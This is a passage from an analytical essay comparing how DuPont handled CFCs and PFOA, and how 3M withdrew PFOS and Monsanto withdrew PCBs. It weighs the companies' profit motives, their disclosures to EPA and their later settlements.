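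By early 1994 DuPont had put more than $500 million into CFC alternatives, which allows an estimate of the profit margin it needed on them. To earn a 10 percent return on $500 million and replace the $18 million a year it was giving up on CFCs, DuPont would have needed $68 million a year after tax. If it sold only a quarter as many pounds as before at five times the old price, sales would be $750 million and the required margin about 9 percent. At ten times the price, 4.5 percent would be enough. Both margins are higher than CFCs had earned, but similar margins led companies to prefer specialty chemicals to bulk ones. If DuPont expected the law to end CFC production anyway, it would lose the $18 million whatever it announced, so the required margin would be lower.

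The investment was the main risk. When DuPont made its announcement, its leading candidate for refrigeration, HFC-134a, was at least five years from sale and had not passed its toxicity tests. Steed told the Los Angeles Times, in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, that a promising solvent for the electronics industry had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. Competitors, including some in Japan, were working on the same problem. But DuPont clearly expected a reward for the risk. With regulators about to end the CFC business, Joseph Glas, director of the company's Freon division, spoke of "tremendous market potential."

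Shrinking supplies of CFCs could also raise their price. EPA estimated in 1988 that the treaty's production cuts might bring CFC makers $7.2 billion in extra profit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. DuPont replied that it expected no windfall, and Smith notes that it held prices down at first to keep customers for the substitutes. Congress then taxed away much of the gain. The tax eventually exceeded 200 percent of the cost of producing CFCs, the trade publication ACHR News reports.

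According to Smith's chronology, DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, so their expiry does not explain why the company turned against CFCs, although people often suppose it does. Patents on the substitutes could have mattered, because they would limit competition in the new market. The economist Vincenzo Denicolò mentions these patents in connection with DuPont's lobbying.

In March 1988, the expected net cost was probably small and may well have been negative. DuPont later did less well than it had hoped, but that does not make the decision a sacrifice in retrospect. Electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for DuPont's solvent, and Congress limited some of the company's substitutes.

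### Whether the science decided it

DuPont's own account of the decision does not include financial motives. Its representative Dwight Bedsole testified that nobody had discussed the decision's financial effect the week the company made it. Heckert recalled that DuPont had resisted speculation but "didn't hesitate to act" once it had hard evidence.

The timing of DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs, in March 1988, supports the view that scientific evidence prompted it. Earlier models had predicted ozone loss in the distant future, but that month the Ozone Trends Panel reported measured losses over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. McFarland had been the panel's only industry member. As soon as the report came out, he and Steed recommended that DuPont end production. Senior managers agreed within days, although they had no refrigerant ready to replace CFCs.

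The account that DuPont followed the science fits the longer record poorly. DuPont organized the opposition to new controls when the Academy predicted 16 percent depletion, and it took more than a year to change its position after the ozone hole appeared. Heckert's letter of 4 March is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the account. He wrote that there was no available measure of how much CFCs had contributed to any observed change in ozone. Yet in the autumn of 1987 research aircraft had detected chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, a finding that Maxwell and Briscoe describe as definitive evidence that chlorine was causing the hole.

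Bedsole's testimony may still be literally true. DuPont had worked out the commercial case for substitutes in 1986, so its managers had no need to go over it again in March 1988. The new findings probably determined when DuPont made the announcement, and the earlier planning explains why it was able to make it. One vice president also argued that other producers would announce their withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to go first and get most of the praise.

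DuPont's 1988 announcement should have changed an observer's opinion of the company only a little, because a manufacturer in its position that cared only about profit would have had good reason to make the same announcement at about the same time. DuPont's competitors saw it that way. A manager at the British producer ICI said it had long been clear that CFCs of this type would eventually disappear.

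Smith found that the management of both the division and the company was consistent throughout, so the shift did not come from more careful managers taking over. Two executives' careers partly support her finding. Heckert was already a senior vice president in 1976, and Glas, who signed the 1986 statement, was still defending the company's CFC policy in 1994. Much the same people fought regulation and then supported it after the evidence and the business prospects had changed.

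### Conduct after the announcement

DuPont's later record on ozone was uneven. In January 1990 it told Congress that ending CFC production by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption." That same month it argued against limits on HCFCs, substitutes that destroy some ozone but much less than CFCs do. DuPont had planned to meet as much as 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs. It warned that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment and keep customers on CFCs longer. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway, and by 1991 DuPont accepted that the most damaging of them needed regulation.

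In October 1991, after United Nations bodies found that ozone loss was accelerating, DuPont adopted 1996 as its own date for leaving CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* reported. It had called essentially the same deadline disastrous 21 months earlier. Its executives also urged EPA to speed up the legal timetable, and President George Bush then announced that American production would end by the close of 1995. The company could point to new science, but it also had substitutes nearly ready by then, and a faster ban would bring it customers sooner. Comparing its announcements with the legal dates in EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) shows how far ahead of the law it was at each stage:

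| Date of announcement | DuPont's date for ending CFC production | Deadline in law or treaty at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 1988 | None given | Half of 1986 production by 1998 |
| October 1991 | 1996 | 2000 |
| March 1993 | End of 1994 | 1 January 1996 |
| Around the end of 1993 | End of 1995 | 1 January 1996 |

The apparent backsliding in the last row came at the government's request. Americans still owned about 140 million vehicle air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and the Clinton administration, worried about shortages, persuaded DuPont to produce CFCs for another year. Both the Los Angeles Times' *Deep-Sixing CFCs* and Roberts (1994), in the trade paper Supermarket News, confirm this. DuPont could make up to 84 million pounds in 1995. Its spokeswoman told Roberts that the earlier plan had rested on a forecast that customers would no longer want CFCs, so DuPont probably expected even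 its promise to finish a year ahead of the law to cost it little.

DuPont reduced its output well before the end. It reported that it had cut the CFCs it made for sale by 75 percent since 1986 and had produced less than its treaty allowance for four years in a row. However, its commitment to stop selling CFCs covered only the United States and other developed countries, and Smith writes that it was still making reduced quantities in 1996. She also criticizes DuPont for keeping its substitutes proprietary when electronics companies such as AT&T were giving away their methods for doing without CFC solvents. The comparison is a little unfair, because AT&T was not in the business of selling solvents.

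DuPont's record outside the CFC business, leaving PFOA aside, was similarly mixed. The company helped draft the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 and broke with its trade association in 1980 to support the Superfund law on hazardous waste sites, but it resisted particular rules that affected its own products. By 1993 it was also a founding member of the Global Climate Coalition, which Linden describes as the corporate world's new version of the CFC alliance for greenhouse gases.

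### Whether DuPont kept its pledge

Smith concludes that DuPont broke its promise, and on the plain words of the pledge she is right. The company had promised to stop production once it had reputable evidence of a threat to health, with no exception for products that customers still needed. In March 1988 it accepted that the evidence justified a complete phase-out, but it continued production for nearly eight years. By the time it stopped selling to developed countries, the law required it to.

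DuPont argued that an abrupt halt would have been irresponsible, because CFCs had no adequate replacement in refrigeration and air conditioning and governments wanted supplies to continue. This defence has some force, especially for 1995, but it is weaker for the earlier years because DuPont was partly responsible for the lack of replacements. It had known since the late 1970s which compounds might work, and had stopped developing them when regulation became less likely. Continuing that work at the old rate from 1981 to 1985 would have cost $15 million to $20 million in all, or about one year's profit from CFCs at the margins of the time. That money would not have paid for any factories, but the work might have settled some of the toxicity questions that DuPont was still trying to answer in 1988.

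## DuPont's handling of PFOA over the same years

While DuPont was fighting and then supporting limits on CFCs, it was collecting evidence about perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA). The company used this detergent-like chemical, which it called C-8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. DuPont started using PFOA in 1951, bought it from the manufacturer, 3M, and released some of it into the air and the Ohio River. Lawsuits later made many of the company's internal papers public, so we can compare what it knew with what it told the authorities.

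### What DuPont learned by 1984

In 1978, DuPont told its staff that 3M had found raised levels of organic fluorine in the blood of workers who handled this type of chemical. DuPont also began its own monitoring that year. On 20 March 1981, 3M warned that PFOA appeared to cause birth defects in rats. DuPont promptly moved all women who might come into contact with PFOA to other parts of the plant. The DuPont employee J. A. Schmid attached a chronology of these events to his *C-8 Meeting Summary* (1984).

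DuPont also tested the blood of eight pregnant employees. One of them had 78 parts per billion (ppb) of PFOA in her blood, while EPA later estimated the average level in Americans' blood at about 5 ppb. In April 1981 she gave birth to a child whom DuPont recorded as normal. The umbilical cord blood contained 55 ppb, so the chemical had crossed the placenta. EPA reconstructed much of this history for its case against DuPont, and the agency's head of enforcement, Granta Nakayama, summarized the case in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005).

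According to EWG, an environmental campaign group, two of seven babies born to these workers had birth defects. If 3 percent of babies ordinarily have a serious defect, two or more of seven would have one by chance about 1.7 percent of the time. Seven births were too few to establish that PFOA was the cause, but the result was unusual enough to justify studying more pregnancies. Later animal studies did not reproduce the eye damage that 3M had seen in rat pups, and in 1982 DuPont concluded that PFOA did not cause birth defects.

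In March and June 1984, DuPont tested drinking water from homes, shops and other sites near the plant. It found 0.8 ppb of PFOA in Little Hocking, Ohio, and 1.5 ppb in Lubeck, West Virginia. At the time, the company had an exposure limit for its workers but none for the public.

### The meeting of May 1984

On 22 May 1984, at least eleven DuPont officials met at the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware, to discuss whether to keep working on ways to eliminate PFOA exposure outside the plant. They agreed that PFOA was not a health hazard at low, long-term exposures. Schmid's summary also included the previous day's news that PFOA was in the Lubeck and Little Hocking water systems. He expected PFOA emissions to the air to rise from 16,000 to 25,200 pounds a year because DuPont planned to make more Teflon powder.

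DuPont's engineers had studied ways to remove PFOA from the powder dryers' exhaust. Burning it would cost about $1 million a year, and capturing it for reuse about $2.5 million a year, on top of the initial investment. Schmid wrote that none of the options made economic sense for the powder business and that they could threaten its survival, but that "from a broader corporate viewpoint the costs are small." Both annual costs were well below the roughly $18 million a year in profit that DuPont later agreed to forgo on CFCs.

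The officials agreed that corporate image and liability would decide the matter. They believed DuPont was already liable for the past 32 years, so they considered only the additional liability from doing nothing. Schmid expected the legal and medical staff to favour total elimination and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it. He predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate emissions from its own plants, using a method not yet developed that would not "economically penalize the business."

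The summary is strong evidence that these officials understood the legal risk, but weaker evidence that they thought they were poisoning anyone, because a company can reasonably fear lawsuits over a chemical it believes is safe. Still, they had just learned that the public was drinking PFOA, and they expected a commercial question to settle the matter.

DuPont took some precautions. *C-8 Environmental Status* (Raines, October 1983) reported plans to reduce discharges to the river by using a different chemical in some processes. The company's estimates of exposure near the plant in *Atmospheric Modeling Studies* (1992) assumed a scrubber on the powder dryer that would remove about three-quarters of the PFOA passing through it. But DuPont also increased production, and it stopped using PFOA only in 2013, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school.

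### What DuPont told EPA

In March 1982, DuPont told EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but did not mention that it had found the same thing in one of its own workers by testing cord blood. In 1997, EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about the chemical under the plant's hazardous waste permit, and DuPont again left out the cord-blood result. EPA received it on 6 March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained it while suing DuPont on behalf of local residents.

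DuPont also kept testing tap water for PFOA. It found 1.9 ppb at two Lubeck businesses in 1987, and 2.2 and 1.4 ppb in a Lubeck home in 1988. In June 1991 it adopted a drinking water guideline of 1 ppb, a level it expected to be harmless even with continuous exposure. In May and August of that year, it found 3.8 to 3.9 ppb in home tap water. DuPont had bought Lubeck's old wells, and the water supplier had drilled new ones 2.7 miles from the plant, but one of the new wells contained 2.4 ppb.

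In February 1990, DuPont told EPA's waste programme that Lubeck's public wells contained PFOA and that it was buying the wells, but it did not include its tap-water results. EPA later called this disclosure misleading because it suggested an old leak, confined to a small area, that DuPont had dealt with. DuPont had considered whether to file a notice under section 8(e), which requires companies to report substantial risks, and decided it did not have to. Residents of Little Hocking learned about the contamination in January 2002, almost 18 years after DuPont first detected it, according to EWG's *DuPont Hid Teflon Pollution For Decades*.

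### EPA's case and DuPont's defence

EPA filed a complaint in July 2004 and settled in December 2005. By then it alleged eight violations, seven under section 8(e) and one under the waste permit. The alleged violations involved the cord-blood and tap-water results, three studies of related chemicals in rats, and two sets of blood tests on local residents, one of which found an average of 67 ppb of PFOA in twelve people. DuPont paid a penalty of $10.25 million and promised to spend $6.25 million on research and on safer chemistry teaching in local schools. EPA (2005) described the penalty as the largest it had ever obtained in an administrative case.

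The theoretical maximum for the cord-blood violation alone was $183.8 million. Nakayama said EPA had accepted much less because it might have lost on important points. The maximum would have fallen to about $6.1 million if a judge had found that the omission did not directly disrupt EPA's assessment of the risk, or to $16.6 million if EPA could penalize DuPont only for the five years before the complaint. EPA might have recovered nothing on the tap-water claim, because the rules of its 1991 audit programme were so confusing that the judge said she had great difficulty making sense of them.

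DuPont said it had interpreted the reporting requirements differently from EPA (*DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, 2005). It settled "without any admission of liability," according to the trade magazine ENR, so no judge ruled on whether it had broken the law. Its best argument about the cord blood was that the human result merely confirmed the rat evidence EPA already had. The science was also unsettled, and even EPA acknowledged considerable uncertainty about the risk in its preliminary assessment of 2003.

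This uncertainty is a reasonable defence of DuPont's decision to keep using PFOA in 1981, but a much weaker defence of its decision to withhold evidence. Reporting the cord-blood result would have cost almost nothing directly, and EPA had no other human evidence that PFOA crossed the placenta. DuPont also had an unusually good opportunity to correct the omission when it joined the 1991 audit programme, through which it settled other section 8(e) violations in 1996. The Center for Public Integrity reports that DuPont paid $3.3 million in a later case over further allegations that it had failed to report possible health risks from its chemicals.

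### The effects on residents and the cost to DuPont

In February 2005, a West Virginia court approved a settlement between DuPont and residents whose water contained PFOA. The settlement created the C8 Science Panel, three epidemiologists who would study whether the chemical was making people ill. They had to decide whether each disease had a "probable link" to PFOA, which the panel defined as a connection that was more likely than not among the residents covered by the lawsuit. The settlement barred these residents from suing over diseases for which the panel found no probable link.

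The panel followed residents, reconstructed their earlier health histories, and checked reported illnesses against medical records. Residents' exposure varied widely, so the panel could compare people with high and low levels. Their blood averaged 83 ppb of PFOA, compared with 2 to 5 ppb among Americans in general, according to the Vermont Department of Health. The main weakness was that the panel had no unexposed comparison group resembling the general population, as its members acknowledge in *Evolution of evidence on PFOA and health* (2020).

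By the end of 2012, the panel had found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol, and high blood pressure caused by pregnancy. It had not found a probable link with birth defects, the concern that had led DuPont to move its female workers. The results show that DuPont's officials were wrong when they agreed in 1984 that low exposures were safe, and that outside researchers could have made good use of the unreported evidence. The officials may still have been sincere, since DuPont could not have known these results at the time.

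The residents' settlement was expected to cost DuPont $108 million at first, according to the activist shareholders' paper *DuPont Shareholders Know More*. Claims Journal (2012) reported that a lawyer for the residents said the panel's findings would require DuPont to spend up to $235 million more on medical monitoring. The main settlements since then have involved several companies, because DuPont spun off its Teflon business as Chemours and the original DuPont became a subsidiary of the agricultural company Corteva.

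| Settlement | Paid by | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' lawsuit, February 2005 | DuPont | $108 million initially, and up to $235 million for medical monitoring |
| EPA reporting case, December 2005 | DuPont | $10.25 million penalty and $6.25 million in projects |
| Residents' injury claims, February 2017 | DuPont and Chemours | About $670 million |
| Hoosick Falls, New York, approved April 2026 | DuPont | $27 million |
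| Federal pollution case, June 2026 | Chemours | $450 million, including a $22.5 million penalty |
| New Jersey, agreed August 2025, approved August 2026 | DuPont, Chemours and Corteva | $875 million over 25 years, plus clean-up |

New Jersey values its settlement with DuPont, Chemours and Corteva at more than $2 billion. Bloomberg Law's *DuPont, Chemours, Corteva Reach Settlement in NJ PFAS Suit* (2025) explains that this includes money the companies must set aside to guarantee the clean-up of four industrial sites. The $2.5 billion in Reuters' *New Jersey's $2.5 billion 'forever chemicals' settlements* (2026) also includes a separate settlement with 3M. Even the smaller figure overstates the cost of PFOA, since the agreement covers other pollution at the four sites.

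The federal case against Chemours concerned releases of PFAS, the family of persistent chemicals that includes PFOA, from three former DuPont plants, including Washington Works. Officials told Fortune (2026) that the settlement does not resolve DuPont's liability for past violations.

### The two chemicals year by year

DuPont's decisions on CFCs and PFOA overlapped for more than a decade:

| Year | CFCs | PFOA |
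|---|---|---|
| 1981–82 | Fights new controls and stops work on substitutes | Finds PFOA in cord blood; reports only the rat evidence to EPA |
| 1984 | Substitute work still halted | Finds PFOA in tap water; officials discuss the cost of cutting emissions |
| 1987 | Supports the Montreal Protocol | Finds 1.9 ppb at two Lubeck businesses |
| 1988 | Announces a phase-out | Finds up to 2.2 ppb in a Lubeck home |
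| 1990 | Tells Congress that a 1996 deadline would be disruptive | Tells EPA about Lubeck's wells but omits the tap-water results |
| 1991 | Adopts a 1996 deadline | Sets a 1 ppb guideline; finds up to 3.9 ppb in homes |
| 1995–97 | Ends production for American customers | Omits the cord-blood result when EPA asks for toxicity data |

DuPont took the 2.2 ppb sample on 12 May 1988, seven weeks after it announced the CFC phase-out. By then it had withheld the cord-blood result for seven years, and it would withhold it for almost thirteen more. A change over time in how careful DuPont was therefore cannot explain the contrast. Anyone who inferred from the 1988 announcement that DuPont was treating its other hazards with the same care would already have been wrong.

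### Why DuPont treated them differently

Outsiders had the evidence about CFCs because university and government scientists measured the ozone layer and published what they found. These scientists did rely on the industry for information about the growth of the CFC market, and DuPont misinformed them. By contrast, DuPont and 3M had most of the evidence about PFOA, and nobody else was testing Lubeck's tap water for it.

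However, DuPont did not act quickly on either chemical once the evidence was public. It announced the CFC phase-out 14 years after Molina and Rowland published their theory, and it kept using PFOA for 12 years after Bilott gave his documents to EPA. When 3M stopped supplying PFOA, DuPont began making its own.

DuPont also expected to profit from replacing CFCs, but it could not expect the same from replacing PFOA, which it bought from another company to use in its own factories. Eliminating the chemical would have made Teflon more expensive to produce without improving it for customers. The 1984 discussion fits this explanation well. The officials were willing to reduce emissions, but Schmid expected them to wait for a method that would not hurt the business, even though DuPont as a whole could easily have afforded the existing methods.

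DuPont's Freon division made CFCs, while its Polymer Products Department was responsible for Teflon. This separation probably explains some of the contrast in how the company handled CFCs and PFOA, since the costs of controlling PFOA looked much larger to the powder business than to the company. But the officials met at headquarters and discussed the whole corporation's image and liability, and Schmid expected the legal and medical staff to oppose the product group. The papers do not show whether Richard Heckert, the chairman who announced the CFC phase-out, knew about the tap water.

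The role of regulators also differed. EPA proposed new controls on CFCs in 1980 but did not begin a priority review of PFOA until 2002, partly because DuPont had not given the agency its most important evidence. EPA's inaction therefore cannot fully explain DuPont's conduct.

DuPont stopped work on CFC substitutes in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation had faded but some public evidence of harm remained. This suggests that public evidence influenced DuPont mainly by making regulation or lawsuits more likely.

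Shapira and Zingales (2026) similarly argue in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* that DuPont could profit from PFOA pollution because litigation, regulation and reputation all failed to deter it. An earlier version of the paper emphasizes the long delay between polluting and paying. At a 10 percent discount rate, a $1 billion bill due in 30 years would have had a present value of only about $57 million in 1984, before allowing for the chance that nobody would sue. Cutting emissions would also have avoided only part of the bill, since DuPont believed it was already liable for three decades of pollution.

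The record best supports the explanation that DuPont based its decisions on net cost. It acted on CFCs when regulation was approaching and it had substitutes to sell, and it delayed on PFOA when it faced no imminent rule and had no profitable replacement. Because regulation and profit both favored acting on CFCs and delaying on PFOA in 1988, we cannot tell how DuPont would have handled a hazard that only it knew about but could have made money by fixing.

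## Two more chemical withdrawals: 3M and Monsanto

3M, the Minnesota company that supplied DuPont with PFOA, announced on 16 May 2000 that it would stop making PFOA and a closely related chemical, perfluorooctane sulfonate (PFOS), which it used for its Scotchgard stain repellent. As with DuPont and CFCs, no law required this. Monsanto, a chemical manufacturer based near St. Louis, had begun a similar withdrawal from polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs) thirty years earlier. In 1988 it also promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent.

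### 3M's announcement of May 2000

3M (2000) said in its press release that the affected products made up about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or roughly $320 million. They included fire-fighting foams, coatings for paper packaging, and much of the Scotchgard line. The company expected the phase-out to cost $200 million, according to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*. Its shares nevertheless rose by $4.125 that day, or 4.8 percent. Something else may have moved the price, but investors do not seem to have considered the exit a serious loss.

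3M presented the decision as a matter of conscience, attributing its exit to "principles of responsible environmental management." Mother Jones' *Coming Clean* (2001) reported that Charles Reich, an executive vice president, maintained that the products were safe. 3M acted before any rule required it to, but in a message the same day to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, EPA wrote that the withdrawal followed negotiations between the agency and 3M. EPA added that the effort had begun with data 3M supplied. 3M also said in its release that the decision "anticipates increasing attention" to chemicals of this kind.

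3M had also had a long time to act. It had made PFOS since 1948, according to *The Scotchgard Papers* by the Environmental Working Group, a campaign group. A 2026 medical review, *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time*, reports that 3M researchers found both PFOS and PFOA in fish in the 1970s. By 1978 the company had also found raised levels of organic fluorine in its workers' blood. 3M warned EPA in 1998 that PFOS builds up in blood, according to the campaign group's *EPA PFAS Timeline*. That year it also sent the agency studies showing liver damage in rats, and in 1999 EPA began an audit of the company's research.

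Finding a chemical in fish or blood does not prove it is harmful, so 3M did not necessarily know in the 1970s what it knew in 1998. But it was much better placed than anyone else to find out. Gaber, Bero and Woodruff (2023), in *The Devil they Knew*, compared once-secret industry documents with the published research on the whole PFAS family. Companies had sold these chemicals since the 1940s, but their toxicity was not publicly established until the late 1990s. 3M left the business quickly if we count from 1998, but took more than twenty years if we count from the findings in fish.

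### DuPont takes over from its supplier

3M's withdrawal did not end exposure to PFOS or PFOA, although EPA's administrator, Carol Browner, said the announcement "will ensure that future exposure to these chemicals will be eliminated," according to EHS Today's *3M To Phase Out Chemicals Used in Scotchgard Line*. PFOS was already in people's blood and in wildlife, and it would stay in the environment for a very long time. PFOA remained in production because DuPont, which had depended on 3M for the chemical, began making its own and kept using it until 2013.

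When a competitor or customer can take over production like this, a withdrawal does less good and is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a careful company gave up $50 million in profit because it valued preventing the injuries at $30 million and seeming careful at $40 million. Suppose competitors take over two-thirds of the sales and cause just as many injuries per sale. Withdrawing then prevents only a third of the injuries, which is worth $10 million to the company. Its net cost rises from $20 million to $40 million, which equals the value of seeming careful, so it no longer has a reason to withdraw.

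A careful company may therefore keep selling in such a market, and a company that leaves may have had a motive other than reducing total injuries. It may not want to cause harm itself, even if someone else will. It may also be worried about lawsuits. Leaving limited 3M's liability for future production whatever DuPont did, since people usually sue companies over chemicals those companies made or used. Fear of lawsuits explains the exit at least as well as concern for the public does.

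A rule that binds every producer would solve the problem of replacement. EPA took a step towards wider action when it sent 3M's reports to the OECD and proposed that governments discuss them. But the agency did not broker a voluntary agreement with DuPont, 3M and other companies to phase out these chemicals until 2006.

### 3M after the withdrawal

3M says that it has ended its production of PFOS, PFOA and related chemicals worldwide, as it promised in 2000, but it continued to make other PFAS for another quarter of a century. Whether this counts as same-hazard conduct depends on how broadly we define the hazard. 3M dealt with its own part of the hazard if we count only PFOS and PFOA, but it gave up just one group of products if we count the manufacture of all fluorinated chemicals that hardly break down. The narrower definition has some justification, because PFAS differ in how readily they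 enter the body. But anyone who took the 2000 announcement to mean that 3M was giving up persistent chemicals in general would have been wrong until the end of 2025.

3M also had a poor record on disclosure, though a better one than the number of violations alone would lead readers to expect. In 2006 it paid $1,521,481 to settle 244 counts under the Toxic Substances Control Act, according to EPA's *3M Company Settlement*. The counts included late reports of substantial risks and failures to notify the agency about new chemicals. The average was about $6,200 per count, compared with about $1.3 million for each of the eight violations in DuPont's settlement the year before.

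The difference came largely from how the violations reached EPA. 3M disclosed all of its violations under an agreement to audit the whole company, and it reviewed 28 business units and facilities. EPA's most important evidence against DuPont had come from an opposing lawyer. EPA made no substantive determination on 234 of 3M's 244 counts, and 3M neither admitted nor denied breaking the law. A company that searches its own files will find more violations than one that doesn't, so the number of counts partly reflects 3M's decision to look. The counts also show that 3M had failed for years to send EPA information that the law required. In August 2000, three months after announcing the phase-out, 3M had asked the agency to reclassify 31 studies and other records as formal notices of substantial risk.

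In December 2022 the company made a second promise. 3M (2022) said it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025, including fluoropolymers (a class of plastics that includes Teflon), fluorinated fluids and PFAS-based additives. It would also "work to" end the use of PFAS in its products by the same date. Its chief executive, Mike Roman, again insisted that the chemicals could be made and used safely, and cited a "rapidly evolving external regulatory and business landscape." By then 3M faced PFAS pollution lawsuits worth billions of dollars. These gave it reason both to stop making the chemicals and to avoid calling them dangerous, so Roman's safety claim tells us little about what 3M's managers believed.

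3M appears to have kept the manufacturing part of its promise. Its 2025 annual report states that it completed the exit at the end of that year, according to ChemSec's *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026). This is the company's own account, but lying to shareholders about closing a business would be risky and hard to hide. ChemSec, which campaigns against hazardous chemicals, disputes only how much the exit achieved, since thousands of 3M products still contain PFAS. After the 2000 withdrawal, a customer replaced 3M as a producer. This time, 3M itself expects to keep using PFAS from other suppliers in some products, as the Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reports.

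The wording of the 2022 promise allowed for this. An outsider can check whether a company has stopped making something, but "work to" commits 3M only to trying, and it can say it tried no matter how many products still contain PFAS. DuPont's pledge to act on "reputable evidence" had a similar weakness.

### Monsanto's partial withdrawal of PCBs

PCBs are stable, fire-resistant liquids that build up in living tissue. Manufacturers used them to insulate transformers and capacitors, and in hydraulic fluids and plasticizers. Monsanto was the only American producer until 1977 and made about half of the world's output, according to *Standard Reference Materials (SRMs) for the Calibration and Validation of Analytical Methods*, a technical paper on PCB testing.

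By 1969 Monsanto, which sold PCBs under the brand name Aroclor, was worried enough about their presence in the environment to set up a committee. The *Minutes of Aroclor "Ad Hoc" Committee* (1969) record that the five people at its first meeting, on 5 September, agreed on three objectives. Their recommendations should permit "continued sales and profits," permit the continued development of new uses, and protect the image of the division and the corporation. Reducing the contamination was not among the objectives, though it could help with the third. Another internal document set out three courses of action: do nothing, stop making PCBs altogether, or "respond responsibly."

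Monsanto chose a course between the first two. From 1970 it withdrew PCBs from uses where they easily escaped, such as plasticizers, but continued to sell them for sealed electrical equipment. It also worked on its own leaks, for example by installing a pit to catch large spills at its plant in Newport, Wales. These measures reduced a real hazard, and it made sense to start with the uses that leaked most. They also suited a company that wanted to keep as much of the business as it could and was as concerned about lawsuits and publicity as about health. Bill Sherman, a lawyer for Washington State, told the Guardian that Monsanto had been "literally graphing" its potential liability against lost profits. His state was suing the company, but the committee's objectives support his reading.

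Monsanto's continued sales also depended on evidence that PCBs were safe, and some of that evidence was fraudulent. The company had commissioned long-term toxicity tests from Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then the largest private testing laboratory in the United States. Rosner and Markowitz, in *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It*, trace the scandal, which ended with the conviction of employees of both the laboratory and Monsanto. The laboratory did about 22,000 studies for many companies, so its fraud went well beyond PCBs. Still, an outsider who knew only of the partial withdrawal would have expected Monsanto to examine the remaining uses more honestly.

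Scott Partridge, a Monsanto vice president, said that the company had voluntarily stopped making and selling PCBs "prior to any federal requirement to do so," according to EcoWatch's *Poison Papers*. This is a fair description of the restrictions that began in 1970, but it is misleading about the end of production in 1977, because Congress had passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, which banned the manufacture of PCBs from 1979. By stopping in 1977, Monsanto gave up only the two years of sales that remained before the ban took effect.

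No other American company made PCBs, so none was ready to take over Monsanto's sales, and the ban then kept newcomers out. Companies abroad, particularly in eastern Europe, went on making PCBs until the mid-1980s, according to *Persistent Threats by Persistent Pollutants*.

### The promise to cut air emissions by 90 percent

Monsanto's next large voluntary commitment followed a 1986 law that required factories to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The law also ordered EPA to put the figures in a public computer database. The first reports revealed "large, often staggering" amounts, as the journalist Cristine Russell wrote, though companies replied that the releases were legal. In 1988 Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions worldwide to 90 percent below their 1987 level by the end of 1992. According to Holmes (1991), a public relations trade report, the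 company already met federal standards, and the pledge was part of a plan to win back public trust.

The pledge cost about $130 million and saved only a little in materials and waste disposal, according to Monsanto's *Environmental Annual Review Questions and Answers* (1994), a briefing for staff who might face awkward questions. The briefing is unusually frank about the company's reasons: Monsanto preferred to cut waste in its own way rather than "at the mercy of prescriptive command and control regulations," expected an advantage when competitors had to follow, and wanted its factories off the lists of top polluters. The $130 million was therefore a gross cost, much of which the company hoped to recover by getting ahead of regulation.

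Monsanto reported that it met the goal. Some of the reductions involved substantial engineering. At its nylon plant in Pensacola, Florida, four projects were to cut emissions of the solvent cyclohexane from 869,000 to 36,000 pounds a year. The campaign group Citizen Action, which was complaining at the time about companies that kept waste out of their figures, credited Monsanto with "real actions to reduce toxic pollution," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Environmentalists List Top Polluters*. The company's own figures show how much the result depends on what one measures:

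| Monsanto's measure | Period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic air emissions, worldwide | 1987–1992 | 90% goal met |
| Toxic air emissions, United States | 1987–1992 | 81% |
| Emissions of known or suspected carcinogens | 1987–1993 | 81% |
| Waste injected into deep wells | 1990–1993 | 27% |

Because the American figure was only 81 percent, Monsanto's foreign plants must have cut emissions by more than 90 percent. If they had produced half of the 1987 emissions, they would have had to cut them by 99 percent. The American reporting law did not cover those plants, so the best results came from the plants that outsiders were least able to check. The pledge also did not cover boilers, which released 1.5 million pounds of hydrogen chloride. In case anyone asked whether Monsanto would have met its goal with the boilers included, the briefing's suggested answer was only that the goal did not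 include them.

The starting figure was uncertain too. Monsanto acknowledged that it became better at estimating releases after the first few years of reporting. If it had overestimated its 1987 emissions by a quarter, a reported cut of 90 percent would really have been 87.5 percent. That would still be a very large reduction, and none of these objections is evidence that the company invented its progress. Critics could raise them because the pledge had a date, a baseline and a number. A case study of the Pensacola plant mentions another goal alongside the 90 percent cut, to make "significant reductions" in deep-well injection by the end of 1992, but this was too vague for anyone to say whether Monsanto achieved it. In 1993 about three-quarters of the toxic waste it released or sent elsewhere still went down such wells.

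Even a precise target can count as a reduction something that has merely changed hands. Monsanto followed the air pledge with a programme for waste of all kinds, and in 1993 the waste it transferred to other sites fell by 20 million pounds. It achieved 9 million pounds of this by recovering and selling more hydrochloric acid. Another 5 million pounds disappeared from its figures because OxyChem bought one of its operations and began reporting that waste itself, and 3.2 million because the reporting rule for ammonia changed. The sale to OxyChem resembles DuPont's takeover of PFOA production, since Monsanto's total fell while the source of the waste kept operating under another owner. (Monsanto did resist one easy gain, by continuing to count ammonium sulfate in the programme after changes to the official list.)

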